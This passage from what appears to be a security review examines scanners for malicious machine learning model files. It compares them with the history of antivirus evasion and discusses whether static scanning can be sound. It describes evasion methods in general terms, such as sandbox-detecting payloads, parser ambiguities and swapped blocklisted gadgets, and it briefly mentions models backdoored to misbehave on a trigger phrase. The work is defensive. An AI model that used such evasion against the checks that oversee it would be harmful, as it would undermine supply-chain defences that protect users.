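Measured figures can now replace the invented ones in the earlier example of 10 malicious files among 10,000. Let b be the share of uploads that are malicious, r the scanner's recall and f its false positive rate. Then:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

In Ali and Case's scan of Hugging Face, b was 41 in 105,000, or about 0.04%. The table assumes that the scanner catches all 41 malicious models and wrongly flags harmless ones at the given rate.

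| False positive rate | Source of the rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | picklescan and ModelScan on 252 harmless pickles | about 6,660 | 0.6% |
| 0.7% | DITTO on 959 harmless pickles | about 735 | 5.3% |

Over the 42 days of uploads, a hub would have to review about 160 warnings a day at the higher rate and 18 at the lower one. A small team could probably manage 18, but at 160 only about one warning a day would be a genuine attack, and reviewers might start dismissing warnings without much thought. For half the warnings to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.04%, or one false alarm per 2,560 harmless models.

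The calculation generously assumes perfect recall, although picklescan caught 23 of the 41 and ModelScan caught 12. The count of 41 is a minimum, but doubling it would raise the precision in the first row to only about 1.2%. Other searches have found different rates of malicious files, partly because they selected and counted files differently.

| Search | Models or files examined | Malicious | Rate |
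|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | 12,973 | 14 | 1 in 930 |
| Ali and Case, spring 2026, Hugging Face only | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,560 |
| Digregorio and colleagues | 77,974 | 23 | 1 in 3,390 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 | 91 | 1 in 7,760 |

The weakest assumption is that false positive rates from a benchmark apply to ordinary uploads. Both rates come from collections of pickles, but many uploads use Safetensors or GGUF, in which a pickle scanner has nothing to flag. The benchmark with the 6.3% rate also contains unusually many YOLO models, which often need `getattr`. Qin and colleagues found "unsafe" labels on only 21 of 8,859 popular pickle files on Hugging Face, and all 21 were false. At that rate, 105,000 uploads would produce about 250 false alarms.

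Ali and Case's check of 10,000 models gives a more direct estimate. The four static scanners together raised 557 false alarms, which would scale to about 5,850 for 105,000 models. Any one scanner would have raised fewer, and a hub that ran only picklescan might see a total much closer to 250. Even 250 false alarms would outnumber the 41 malicious models by about six to one.

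## What the history of antivirus evasion teaches

Antivirus companies began scanning files for harmful code in the late 1980s. Most of the methods that now defeat model scanners resemble older ones that virus writers used, and the history of antivirus software shows which defenses lasted.

### From byte signatures to emulators

The first antivirus programs searched files for byte signatures. Nachenberg (1997) explains in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* that a signature was a sequence of instructions unique to one virus and present in every copy of it. Researchers analysed each new virus, chose a sequence and added it to the scanner's list. This worked as long as all copies of a virus were identical.

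Virus writers responded with encryption. An encrypted virus keeps its main part scrambled, and a short routine unscrambles it when the virus runs. Suppose the main part were the text "print hello". Moving each letter one place along the alphabet gives "qsjou ifmmp", and moving it two places gives "rtkpv jgnnq". A signature for "print hello" matches neither copy. But both copies need a routine that moves the letters back, so scanners searched for that instead. These routines were short, so their signatures were too, and short signatures match more harmless programs by accident.

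Polymorphic viruses, which appeared in 1990, also changed the decryption routine, using a built-in mutation engine to write a new one for every infection. Ször and Ferrie, in *Hunting For Metamorphic*, recall early tests in which scanners missed up to 10% of the files infected by viruses that used one well-known engine. Even a few misses mattered, because the surviving copies could infect the whole computer again.

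Emulation solved much of this problem. The scanner runs the suspicious program on a simulated processor, where it can't harm the real computer, and waits for the virus to decrypt itself. It then searches the simulated memory for an ordinary signature. But the scanner has to stop at some point, because nobody will use one that takes five minutes on every file. If it stops too early, a virus can outlast it by starting with instructions that do nothing.

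### Metamorphic code and heuristics

A metamorphic virus rewrites its own code in each generation, so it has no fixed body to decrypt. It might replace instructions with equivalent ones or insert useless ones. The Ghost virus, discovered in 2000, could put its ten subroutines in any order, which gives 10! = 3,628,800 versions. Scanners could still find Ghost with a signature because the subroutines themselves stayed the same, but more complex viruses left nothing constant to search for.

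Scanners therefore relied more on heuristics, which are rules about how viruses tend to look or behave. For example, the Zmist virus could make part of an infected program at least 32 kilobytes larger in memory without enlarging it on disk. A scanner can check for that mismatch, but harmless compressed programs have it too. Scanners also applied heuristics to a program's behaviour in the emulator. Some viruses evaded these checks by spreading only on certain days or only when the computer had an internet connection.

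### Packers, sandboxes and reputation

A packer compresses or encrypts a whole program and adds code that restores it when it runs, so an attacker can give old malware new bytes with little effort. Panda Security, an antivirus company, found that 77% of the new malware its online scanner detected in January 2007 used a packer, while very few harmless programs in its collection did. Packing may therefore be a warning sign, but it isn't proof of malware, because developers of harmless software also use packers to protect their intellectual property and prevent licence abuse (*When Malware is Packin' Heat*, 2020). Automatic unpacking is also difficult, because general-purpose unpackers often rely on assumptions that real packers may not meet (Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues, *SoK*, 2015).

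A sandbox runs a program in isolation and records what it does, so analysts don't have to unpack it. Malware writers responded with programs that check for signs of monitoring and behave harmlessly if they find any. Dynamic tools for model files, such as ModelShield, are vulnerable to the same trick.

Antivirus companies also collect reports, called telemetry, about the files on customers' computers. A program that appeared an hour ago on three computers deserves more suspicion than one that millions of people have used for years. Checking how common a file is works well against mutation because every new variant starts out rare. But attackers can forge telemetry. Batchelder and Jia (2013) describe how somebody could submit a specially made file with false telemetry to trick a company into creating a signature that matches harmless software. Popularity on Hugging Face can also be manipulated,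 as the fake OpenAI repository's inflated download count showed.

### Altered copies of known viruses

Christodorescu and Jha (2004), in *Testing Malware Detectors*, tested how well scanners detected known viruses after simple changes. They took eight Visual Basic viruses that three commercial scanners all detected, and altered them by renaming variables, inserting useless code, reordering instructions or encoding the code as text. This produced between 31 and 5,592 versions of each virus, all as harmful as the original. The table shows the average share of altered versions that each scanner missed, for four of the viruses.

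| Virus | Norton | Sophos | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova | 12% | 12% | 75% |
| Melissa | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Lucky2 | 85% | 100% | 53% |
| Yovp | 56% | 100% | 38% |

The researchers also worked out the scanners' secret signatures. They encoded part of a virus to hide it from the scanner, then checked whether the scanner still recognised the rest. If it didn't, the hidden part overlapped the signature. By repeatedly halving the hidden part, they could find each line of the signature. For a virus with n lines and a signature of k lines, the number of scans grows at most in proportion to k log n, so even a long virus needs few scans.

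In five of the 12 cases in the table, the signature was the entire virus, and the scanner missed between 75% and 100% of the altered versions. Shorter signatures usually did better, but their miss rates ranged from 5% to 85%. Matching text also caused a false alarm when the antivirus program on one of the researchers' computers quarantined a draft of their paper that contained the signatures.

Christodorescu and Jha warn that eight viruses are too few to rank the products. The antivirus industry objected to tests of this kind. Virus Bulletin's *Test company creates malware* (2006) reports that Consumer Reports made 5,500 variants of known viruses to test 12 products. A Virus Bulletin consultant replied that making them was unnecessary because people were already writing plenty of new viruses. This objection is weaker for model files, since researchers have few genuine attacks to test with.

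### Values that a scanner cannot work out

By 2007, researchers had built detectors that looked for what a program does instead of particular bytes. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) defeated one by replacing each constant they wanted to hide, such as the location of the next function to call, with a calculation that always gives the same result but is hard to work out without running it.

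A simple example of such a calculation is:

100 + (n × (n + 1)) mod 2

The result is 100 for every whole number n, because either n or n + 1 is even. A scanner that doesn't recognise this has to allow for 101 as well. Moser and colleagues also built a much harder version from logical formulas that no combination of inputs can satisfy. The program tries random inputs and always gets "false". A scanner could be certain of that answer in advance only by solving a type of problem that has no known fast general method.

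They applied this to three worms and tested four commercial scanners. Kaspersky and Ikarus missed all three worms, while McAfee and AntiVir each missed one. McAfee and AntiVir were partly matching data that the researchers had left unchanged, and altering a few bytes of it defeated them too. The research detector also missed all three. It looked for a program that finds the name of its own file and then copies the file, but it could no longer identify which functions the program called.

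The changes put little burden on the attacker. With the simpler calculations, the code in a large set of Linux programs grew by an average of 237%, and demanding programs took about 50% longer to run. Moser and colleagues concluded that static analysis needs to be combined with dynamic analysis.

That result applies only partly to pickles. The pickle machine has no arithmetic or branches, so a pickle has to call an outside function to do such a calculation, and a scanner can see that import. A scanner can still miss a hidden value, as picklescan did with PyTorch's magic number. The result applies much more directly to the bytecode in Keras's Lambda layers and to TensorFlow graphs, which can both contain calculations and loops.

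### Thirty-six scanners and their parsers

An attacker can also leave a virus unchanged and alter only the file around it. In their 2012 paper *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, Jana and Shmatikov described 45 ways to do this and tested them on 36 antivirus scanners, all of which were vulnerable to some of them. They used very simple viruses, including EICAR, a harmless test file that antivirus programs detect. They counted an attack only if the scanner caught the original file but missed the altered version, and an ordinary program could still open the altered version.

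Some attacks made the scanner misidentify the file's format. A TAR archive, for example, begins with the name of its first file, and that name can start with the bytes that identify another format. Other attacks made the scanner misread a format it had identified correctly. In one, the header of a harmless file in a TAR archive gave the wrong length, which made the header's checksum wrong too. Thirty-five scanners ignored the checksum, relied on the length and missed the infected file that came next. The standard Linux program `tar` detected the bad checksum, searched for the next header and extracted the virus.

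Picklescan's checksum flaw arose because the scanner checked a value that the loader ignored. Making a scanner more tolerant is not always safer, though, because the flaw here was that the scanners ignored a value that the extracting program checked.

Jana and Shmatikov found many of the flaws automatically. Their software changed one field in the header of a clean file and checked that an application still accepted the file. The software then made the same change to an infected file and sent it to VirusTotal, which ran the scanners. This revealed errors in 21 products.

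They argue that writing a better parser won't solve the problem. Format specifications leave gaps, and applications accept many files that violate them, each application in its own way. In one case, `tar` extracted a malformed archive that File Roller could not open, even though File Roller is a graphical front end for `tar`. They suggest, among other remedies, that the scanner and the application share parsing code. ClamAV already did this for gzip files and resisted two attacks that fooled other scanners. That result supports DITTO's use of the real loader to unpack model files.

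The results overstate the danger to someone with antivirus software on their own computer, because the software can scan a file again after the user extracts it from an archive. A model user may not get this second scan, because `torch.load` can read a pickle straight from the archive without saving it as a separate file.

These problems have persisted. The 2024 Chaos Computer Club talk *Fearsome File Formats* notes that ambiguous files "are still there". *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) studied Magika, a machine learning model that Google uses to identify each file's type and choose the right malware detector for it. Changing a handful of bytes was enough to send files to the wrong detector.

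### What antivirus still achieved

Scanners remained useful against common malware. More than 10,000 DOS viruses existed by November 1996, but only a small minority were polymorphic. Christodorescu and Jha report that testing labs certified a product only if it detected every virus on a current list of those spreading among users and at least 90% of those found only in collections. These tests covered known viruses, so a certified product could still miss altered copies.

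Scanners also made successful attacks take more work. According to Ször and Ferrie, writing a new polymorphic virus took weeks or months, and bugs often kept it from spreading, while a researcher might need only minutes or days to detect it. Ször, Ferrie and Nachenberg worked for the antivirus company Symantec, so they may have been biased towards the defenders. But many malware writers reused existing code, and a scanner that recognises old code stops the least skilled of them.

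Model scanners show a similar pattern. picklescan did well on the PickleBall collection but much worse on the malicious uploads from spring 2026, many of which seem to have been built to evade scanners.

### Where the comparison holds

Attackers can test a file against a public scanner before releasing it, just as virus writers could. This is even easier for model files because anyone can read picklescan's blocklist, whereas Christodorescu and Jha had to work out antivirus signatures by trial and error.

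Both kinds of list also grow mainly after somebody discloses an attack. An entry on picklescan's list covers more than a typical virus signature, because it applies to every pickle that imports the function by that name, whatever else the pickle contains. But once a function is listed, an attacker can switch to another gadget.

Antivirus scanners and model scanners have nearly the same parsing problems. Jana and Shmatikov tested antivirus scanners on 11 archive formats, and no scanner could open more than six. Model scanners later had the same trouble with compressed Joblib files and old TAR archives.

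### Where it fails

Ordinary programs need to open files, start other programs and use the network, so an antivirus company can't reject a program just because it does these things. Loading a model requires very few kinds of operations, so allowlists are far more practical for models than for other software. It is also easier to treat hidden imports as suspicious, because there is little legitimate reason to hide them in a file that only has to rebuild tensors.

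A model hub also sees more of the attacks than early antivirus companies did. Those companies had to wait for someone to send them a sample of a new virus, which by then might already have spread on floppy disks. Hugging Face stores every file people upload, and knows when each one arrived and which account sent it. When its scanner improves, the company can rescan old files and disable the malicious ones before more people download them. A model file doesn't rewrite itself between downloads, so once the hub identifies a malicious file, it can find exact copies on its site by their hash.

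The biggest difference between model scanning and antivirus is that model developers can replace the risky format. Programs have to contain instructions, so antivirus companies never had that option, but most models can be stored in Safetensors instead of pickle. Python files in a repository are still a risk, but switching leaves fewer files that are hard to judge.

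## Whether static scanning can be sound

A scanner is sound for a given format, loader and definition of harm if no file it passes causes that harm when the loader opens it. Whether such a scanner can exist depends on all three. Specifying the loader includes specifying its version, its settings and the packages installed alongside it, since any of these can change what happens when the same file is opened.

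### Which loader, and what harm

One malicious model in the collection that Kellas and colleagues assembled has harmful instructions after a STOP opcode. Python's ordinary loader never reaches them, so a scanner that passes the file is correct if that loader is used. But a program that loads the file in an unusual way could continue past STOP and run them.

Soundness depends as much on how harm is defined. Digregorio and colleagues relabelled 21 malicious files as harmless, including one that compiles malicious code and returns it without running it. They reasoned that people load a model to use it as a model, so nobody would run the returned code. Kellas and colleagues use a broader definition that covers a pickle that replaces one of the model's methods with the attacker's code, which runs when the user calls that method. A scanner that is sound only for harm during loading could still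 pass such a file.

A definition can also be too easy to satisfy. For example, any scanner that reads imports correctly can decide whether a file imports a name outside a fixed list. But this only describes the file's text, and users want to know what the file will do.

### Why no perfect checker exists

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. For example, a text search can determine whether a program contains the word "hello", but by Rice's theorem no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever prints "hello".

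The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, shows that a perfect virus detector would solve this problem. The same construction works with printing. Take any program Q and build this one around it:

```
program P:
    run Q, discarding anything it prints
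    print "hello"
```

P prints "hello" only if Q finishes. A scanner that could always tell whether P prints "hello" could also always tell whether Q finishes, which is impossible. P has to discard Q's output because Q might print "hello" itself and then run forever. Evans handles the same problem by redirecting Q's changes to a temporary copy of the files.

Fred Cohen, one of the first researchers to study computer viruses, used a more direct argument. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by copying itself into them. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, supposed that a perfect detector, D, existed and described a program that asks D about itself:

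```
program CV:
    if D(CV) answers "virus":
        do nothing
    otherwise:
        infect another program
```

If D classifies CV as a virus, CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D classifies CV as not a virus, CV infects another program, so D is wrong. D could avoid being wrong only by never returning a result.

CV can always contain a copy of D because D is a program. An attacker who downloads an open-source scanner has much the same advantage, but uses the scanner before releasing the file rather than while the file runs.

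Cohen also pointed out that a defender can always detect any given virus, and an attacker can always get past any given detector. His example virus put the number 1234567 on the first line of every program it infected. A check for that line would stop the virus only until somebody changed the number, and blocklists have the same weakness.

### What the proofs leave open

These proofs rule out a checker that answers correctly for every program, but not one that makes only one kind of mistake. As Evans notes, a checker that flags everything has no false negatives, and one that flags nothing has no false positives.

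A useful sound scanner would pass a file only if it could prove the file harmless, so it would reject some harmless files. Compilers for many programming languages already work this way. They reject a program that multiplies two text strings, even if that line would never run. Programmers accept this because they can usually rewrite the line.

In theory, a scanner could also get around the halting problem, because real computers have finite memory. It could simulate a program until the program either finished or returned to an earlier state, which would mean it was looping forever. Evans explains that this is hopeless in practice because even 16 kilobytes of memory, or 131,072 bits, can be in 2^131,072 different states.

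### Pickles run in a straight line

The pickle machine has no loops or jumps, so a pickle with n opcodes takes at most n steps. The halting problem therefore doesn't arise for the opcodes themselves.

A scanner can therefore follow every import and call, as DITTO does. The exception is a pickle that calls a function to produce a name and then imports whatever has that name. The scanner can't determine the name without making the call, but it can detect that the name is unknown and reject the file.

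The difficulty comes from the callables. If a pickle can call `eval`, the argument can be any Python program, including one with loops and conditions, and Rice's theorem applies to that program. Even `print` needs care, because when it is given an object that isn't text, it calls that object's method for converting itself to text, and that method could do anything.

But an attacker writes only the pickle. The callables come from libraries that other people wrote, and an allowlist contains a limited number of them, so reviewers can examine each approved callable once instead of analysing the behaviour of every uploaded file from scratch. Rice's theorem means that no single method works for all functions, but reviewers can leave off the allowlist any function they can't prove harmless.

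### Five conditions for a sound check

Suppose reviewers have approved a list of callables. Call the computer's state "good" if no harm has happened and every approved callable still behaves as the reviewers expected. The argument for soundness then goes one opcode at a time:

1. The computer is in a good state when loading starts.
2. Each opcode either rearranges the pickle machine's own data or runs an approved callable.
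3. An approved callable, whatever its arguments, leaves the computer in a good state.
4. The computer is therefore still in a good state after the last opcode.

This works only if five conditions hold, and researchers have published failures of all five.

| Condition | A published failure |
|---|---|
| The scanner reads the same instructions as the loader | Four scanners missed 19 of the 22 loading paths that Liu and colleagues found |
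| Every callable is harmless for all arguments | A Keras model could call one of Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off |
| Every name refers to the code that reviewers examined | In a test by Pradhan and colleagues, a package replaced the approved `OrderedDict` |
| The scanner rejects a file after any error | picklescan failed on a disguised magic number and then reported zero infected files |
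| Nothing changes between the scan and the load | An attacker could alter a repository in the 0.3 seconds between diffusers' check and its load |

#### The same reading

DITTO meets most of this condition by letting the machine learning framework unpack the file. However, Qin and colleagues send each pickle to their own trace generator instead of Python's pickle machine, so the two could still interpret an opcode differently.

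Python also has more than one pickle machine, one written in Python and a faster one in C. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) looks for discrepancies between Python's pickle implementations by fuzzing (testing programs on large numbers of generated inputs). If two implementations process a file differently, a scanner that matches one will be wrong about how the other processes it.

#### Harmless callables

This is the hardest condition to meet, because a callable has to be harmless for every argument and after any sequence of earlier calls. The condition also has to cover code that runs without an explicit call, such as a module's top-level code or a `__setstate__` method.

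A function that loads a second file fails the test, since the scanner never inspects that file. ModelScan missed three malicious models in Kellas and colleagues' collection because each used an ordinary library function to load more malicious content while running.

PickleBall's guarantee resembles soundness. If its information about a library's types is correct, it raises an error whenever a pickle invokes a callable that the model's class doesn't need. The guarantee doesn't cover misuse of callables that the class does need. Kellas and colleagues compare such misuse to return-to-libc attacks, in which an attacker who can't add code to a program exploits functions already in it.

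PyTorch's allowlist seems to rest on its developers' judgement rather than a proof. A proof would be difficult because much of PyTorch is compiled C code that Python analysis tools can't follow, as Kellas and colleagues found with PickleBall.

#### Genuine names and unchanged files

Users may install a different version of a library from the one reviewers examined. Kellas and colleagues generated a new policy for an updated version of FlagEmbedding, a text-search library. The old and new policies shared 90% of their combined entries, and the same models still loaded, but a reviewer would still have to check the new entries. A function's code can also change while its name stays the same, and comparing names would not reveal this.

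Checking that the file itself hasn't changed is easier. The scanner can record the file's hash, and the user's software can refuse to load a file with a different hash. This doesn't protect the installed packages, so somebody has to check those separately.

#### What a restricted loader gets for free

A restricted loader meets three of the conditions by design. It checks the instructions it is about to run, stops when it hits an error and leaves no gap between checking and loading. It still depends on the allowed callables being harmless and their names being genuine. A static scanner with the same allowlist has to meet all five, so it is harder to make sound.

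Both approaches reject some harmless models. PyTorch's restricted loader rejected between 1.8% and 42.5% of them, depending on the test and on which files the testers counted as harmless. A list short enough for reviewers to prove every callable on it harmless might reject more. A sound check for pickles therefore looks possible for plain weights stored by a few well-studied libraries, but much less realistic for a hub that accepts any Python object from any library.

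### Formats that hold only data

Kellas and colleagues observe that a format's security depends on how much its operations can express. Safetensors has no callables, so a scanner doesn't have to prove that any are harmless for all arguments, and an attacker has no callable's name to redirect. They report that Safetensors is considered secure after independent audits.

The remaining checks are mostly arithmetic. For example, a 10-by-10 table of 4-byte numbers needs 400 bytes, so a scanner can confirm that the file sets aside exactly 400 bytes and that they lie inside the file. Because these calculations always finish, a scanner can verify the layout of every file without rejecting any valid one, which the proofs rule out for programs in general.

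Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, had already described this solution. A virus can't infect a system in which nobody can alter the programs and the programs don't use information to make decisions. His example was a system whose only function displayed a file and could not change it. Cohen thought such systems too restrictive for scientific work or software development, but loading weights needs little more than copying numbers.

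He also warned that data and programs are not fundamentally different, because "information only has meaning in its interpretation". The chat template in a GGUF file, for example, is text that other software runs as a program. A file that holds only data is safe only if every program that reads it treats it as data.

#### Errors in the loader

A malformed file can still exploit a memory error in the loader. To rule this out, developers would have to show that the loader handles every possible file correctly. This is demanding, but the loader is one fairly small program that they control, and they can do the work once per version. A pickle reviewer has to do similar work for every approved callable.

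#### What the model produces

Even a perfect check of a file's layout does not test how the model behaves. Someone may have trained the model to give wrong answers or write harmful commands when a certain phrase appears in the prompt.

In theory, a checker could test every prompt up to a fixed length, provided the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens, which is too many to test. Checking the weights for bad behaviour is therefore a different problem from checking the file for code, and users can't infer anything about one from a scanner that is sound for the other.

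Digregorio and colleagues add that sharing only weights moves some of the risk elsewhere, because users still need the model's architecture, any custom layers and the code that prepares its inputs. If these come from the same untrusted source as the weights, a safe weights file gives little protection.

### What a test run can miss

Dynamic analysis avoids many of the problems static scanners have in reading a file, because the real loader opens the file, but it observes only some runs. A file that does nothing harmful in a test may still contain harmful code that runs only under conditions the test didn't provide.

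Cohen's 1987 paper includes a virus that does no harm until after 1984. A pickle's opcodes can't express such a condition, but the code that a pickle passes to `eval` can. Watching a program run for longer doesn't solve the problem. Evans points out that if a tester stops after a million steps, there is always another program that finishes one step later.

One of Pradhan and colleagues' sample attacks checks for signs that it is running on a virtual machine, as it would be in many test environments, and does nothing if it finds them. ModelTracer did not flag the model containing this attack. It might have missed the attack even without this check, because the attack only reads and prints a file, which ModelTracer doesn't treat as malicious.

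Digregorio and colleagues don't claim that their tool, RE-MOAT, would withstand an attacker who tried to evade it. They knew of no publicly shared model that used such evasion, so the weakness may matter little at present. But attackers have had little reason to evade dynamic tools while most hubs rely on static ones, and this could change quickly if a large hub adopted dynamic analysis.

Some tools also monitor too few stages of a model's use. Ali and Case note that DynaHug monitors only loading, so it can't detect an attack that starts when the model makes a prediction. ModelShield runs the model on an input as well, but no set of test inputs can cover every possible trigger.

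Dynamic analysis can still catch attacks concealed by harmless-looking names. In Pradhan and colleagues' test of the replaced `OrderedDict`, ModelTracer flagged 821 of 1,000 models, while PyTorch's restricted loader stopped 39. A hub would probably not do as well, because its test computers would have the genuine `OrderedDict` and loading the model would not call the malicious replacement.

#### Monitoring on the user's computer

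Hidden triggers matter less if the monitor keeps running while the user works with the model and can block harmful actions. Evans sees no theoretical barrier to making such a monitor perfect. The difficulty is defining malicious behaviour precisely enough to block all of it without blocking useful programs.

Cohen was more pessimistic and argued that precise detection by behaviour is impossible too. His example was a compiler that compiles a new version of itself, which counts as a virus under his definition. The same action can be legitimate or malicious depending on the compiler's input, so a behaviour monitor would have to judge the input by its appearance.

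A monitor can avoid that judgement by blocking every action outside a short list, even if some of the blocked actions are legitimate. This would be too restrictive for a general-purpose computer, but it may be practical for models because they need so few actions. RE-MOAT's list has 27 entries. For each new entry, an analyst has to confirm that an untrusted model couldn't abuse it, which takes 10 minutes to 3 hours. That is much less work than proving hundreds of callables harmless.

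RE-MOAT currently records violations but doesn't block them. Digregorio and colleagues think the approach could work for live monitoring, but it would need a faster way to follow the model's system calls.

### Three views of what to rely on

Digregorio and colleagues want to use scanning as one layer among several. Static scanners can reject known attacks with little computation, and restricted loaders can block particular dangerous mechanisms. Dynamic analysis can then look for new attacks and attacks that start after loading. This is sensible for a hub, which has to process millions of files and can't choose its users' loaders. But layers help only if they fail on different files. All five of Hugging Face's scanners passed the model that relied on a replaced `OrderedDict`, so running five was no better than running one for that model. More layers can also mean more false alarms.

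Kellas and colleagues put more weight on enforcement at load time. They argue that a blocklist can never be complete, so the program that runs the pickle should also limit what it can do. The five conditions support this view, since a restricted loader meets three of them automatically. But Pradhan and colleagues point out that users can turn the restrictions off, which some popular libraries require. A better allowlist for those libraries would therefore improve safety more than another warning against turning the restrictions off.

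The third view is that people should stop sharing models in formats that can run code. Hugging Face created Safetensors as a safer alternative to pickle, and scikit-learn's developers describe ONNX as their most secure option for sharing models. In theory this is the strongest position, because it removes the need to decide whether a file's code will behave maliciously, which Rice's theorem shows no scanner can do correctly in every case.

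Kellas and colleagues expect pickle to remain in use for years, though they don't oppose the switch. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face were available only as pickles. Pickles also return when people adapt models that were originally released in Safetensors. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle recording the training settings. Such settings are mostly names and numbers, so a plain text file could probably have held them.
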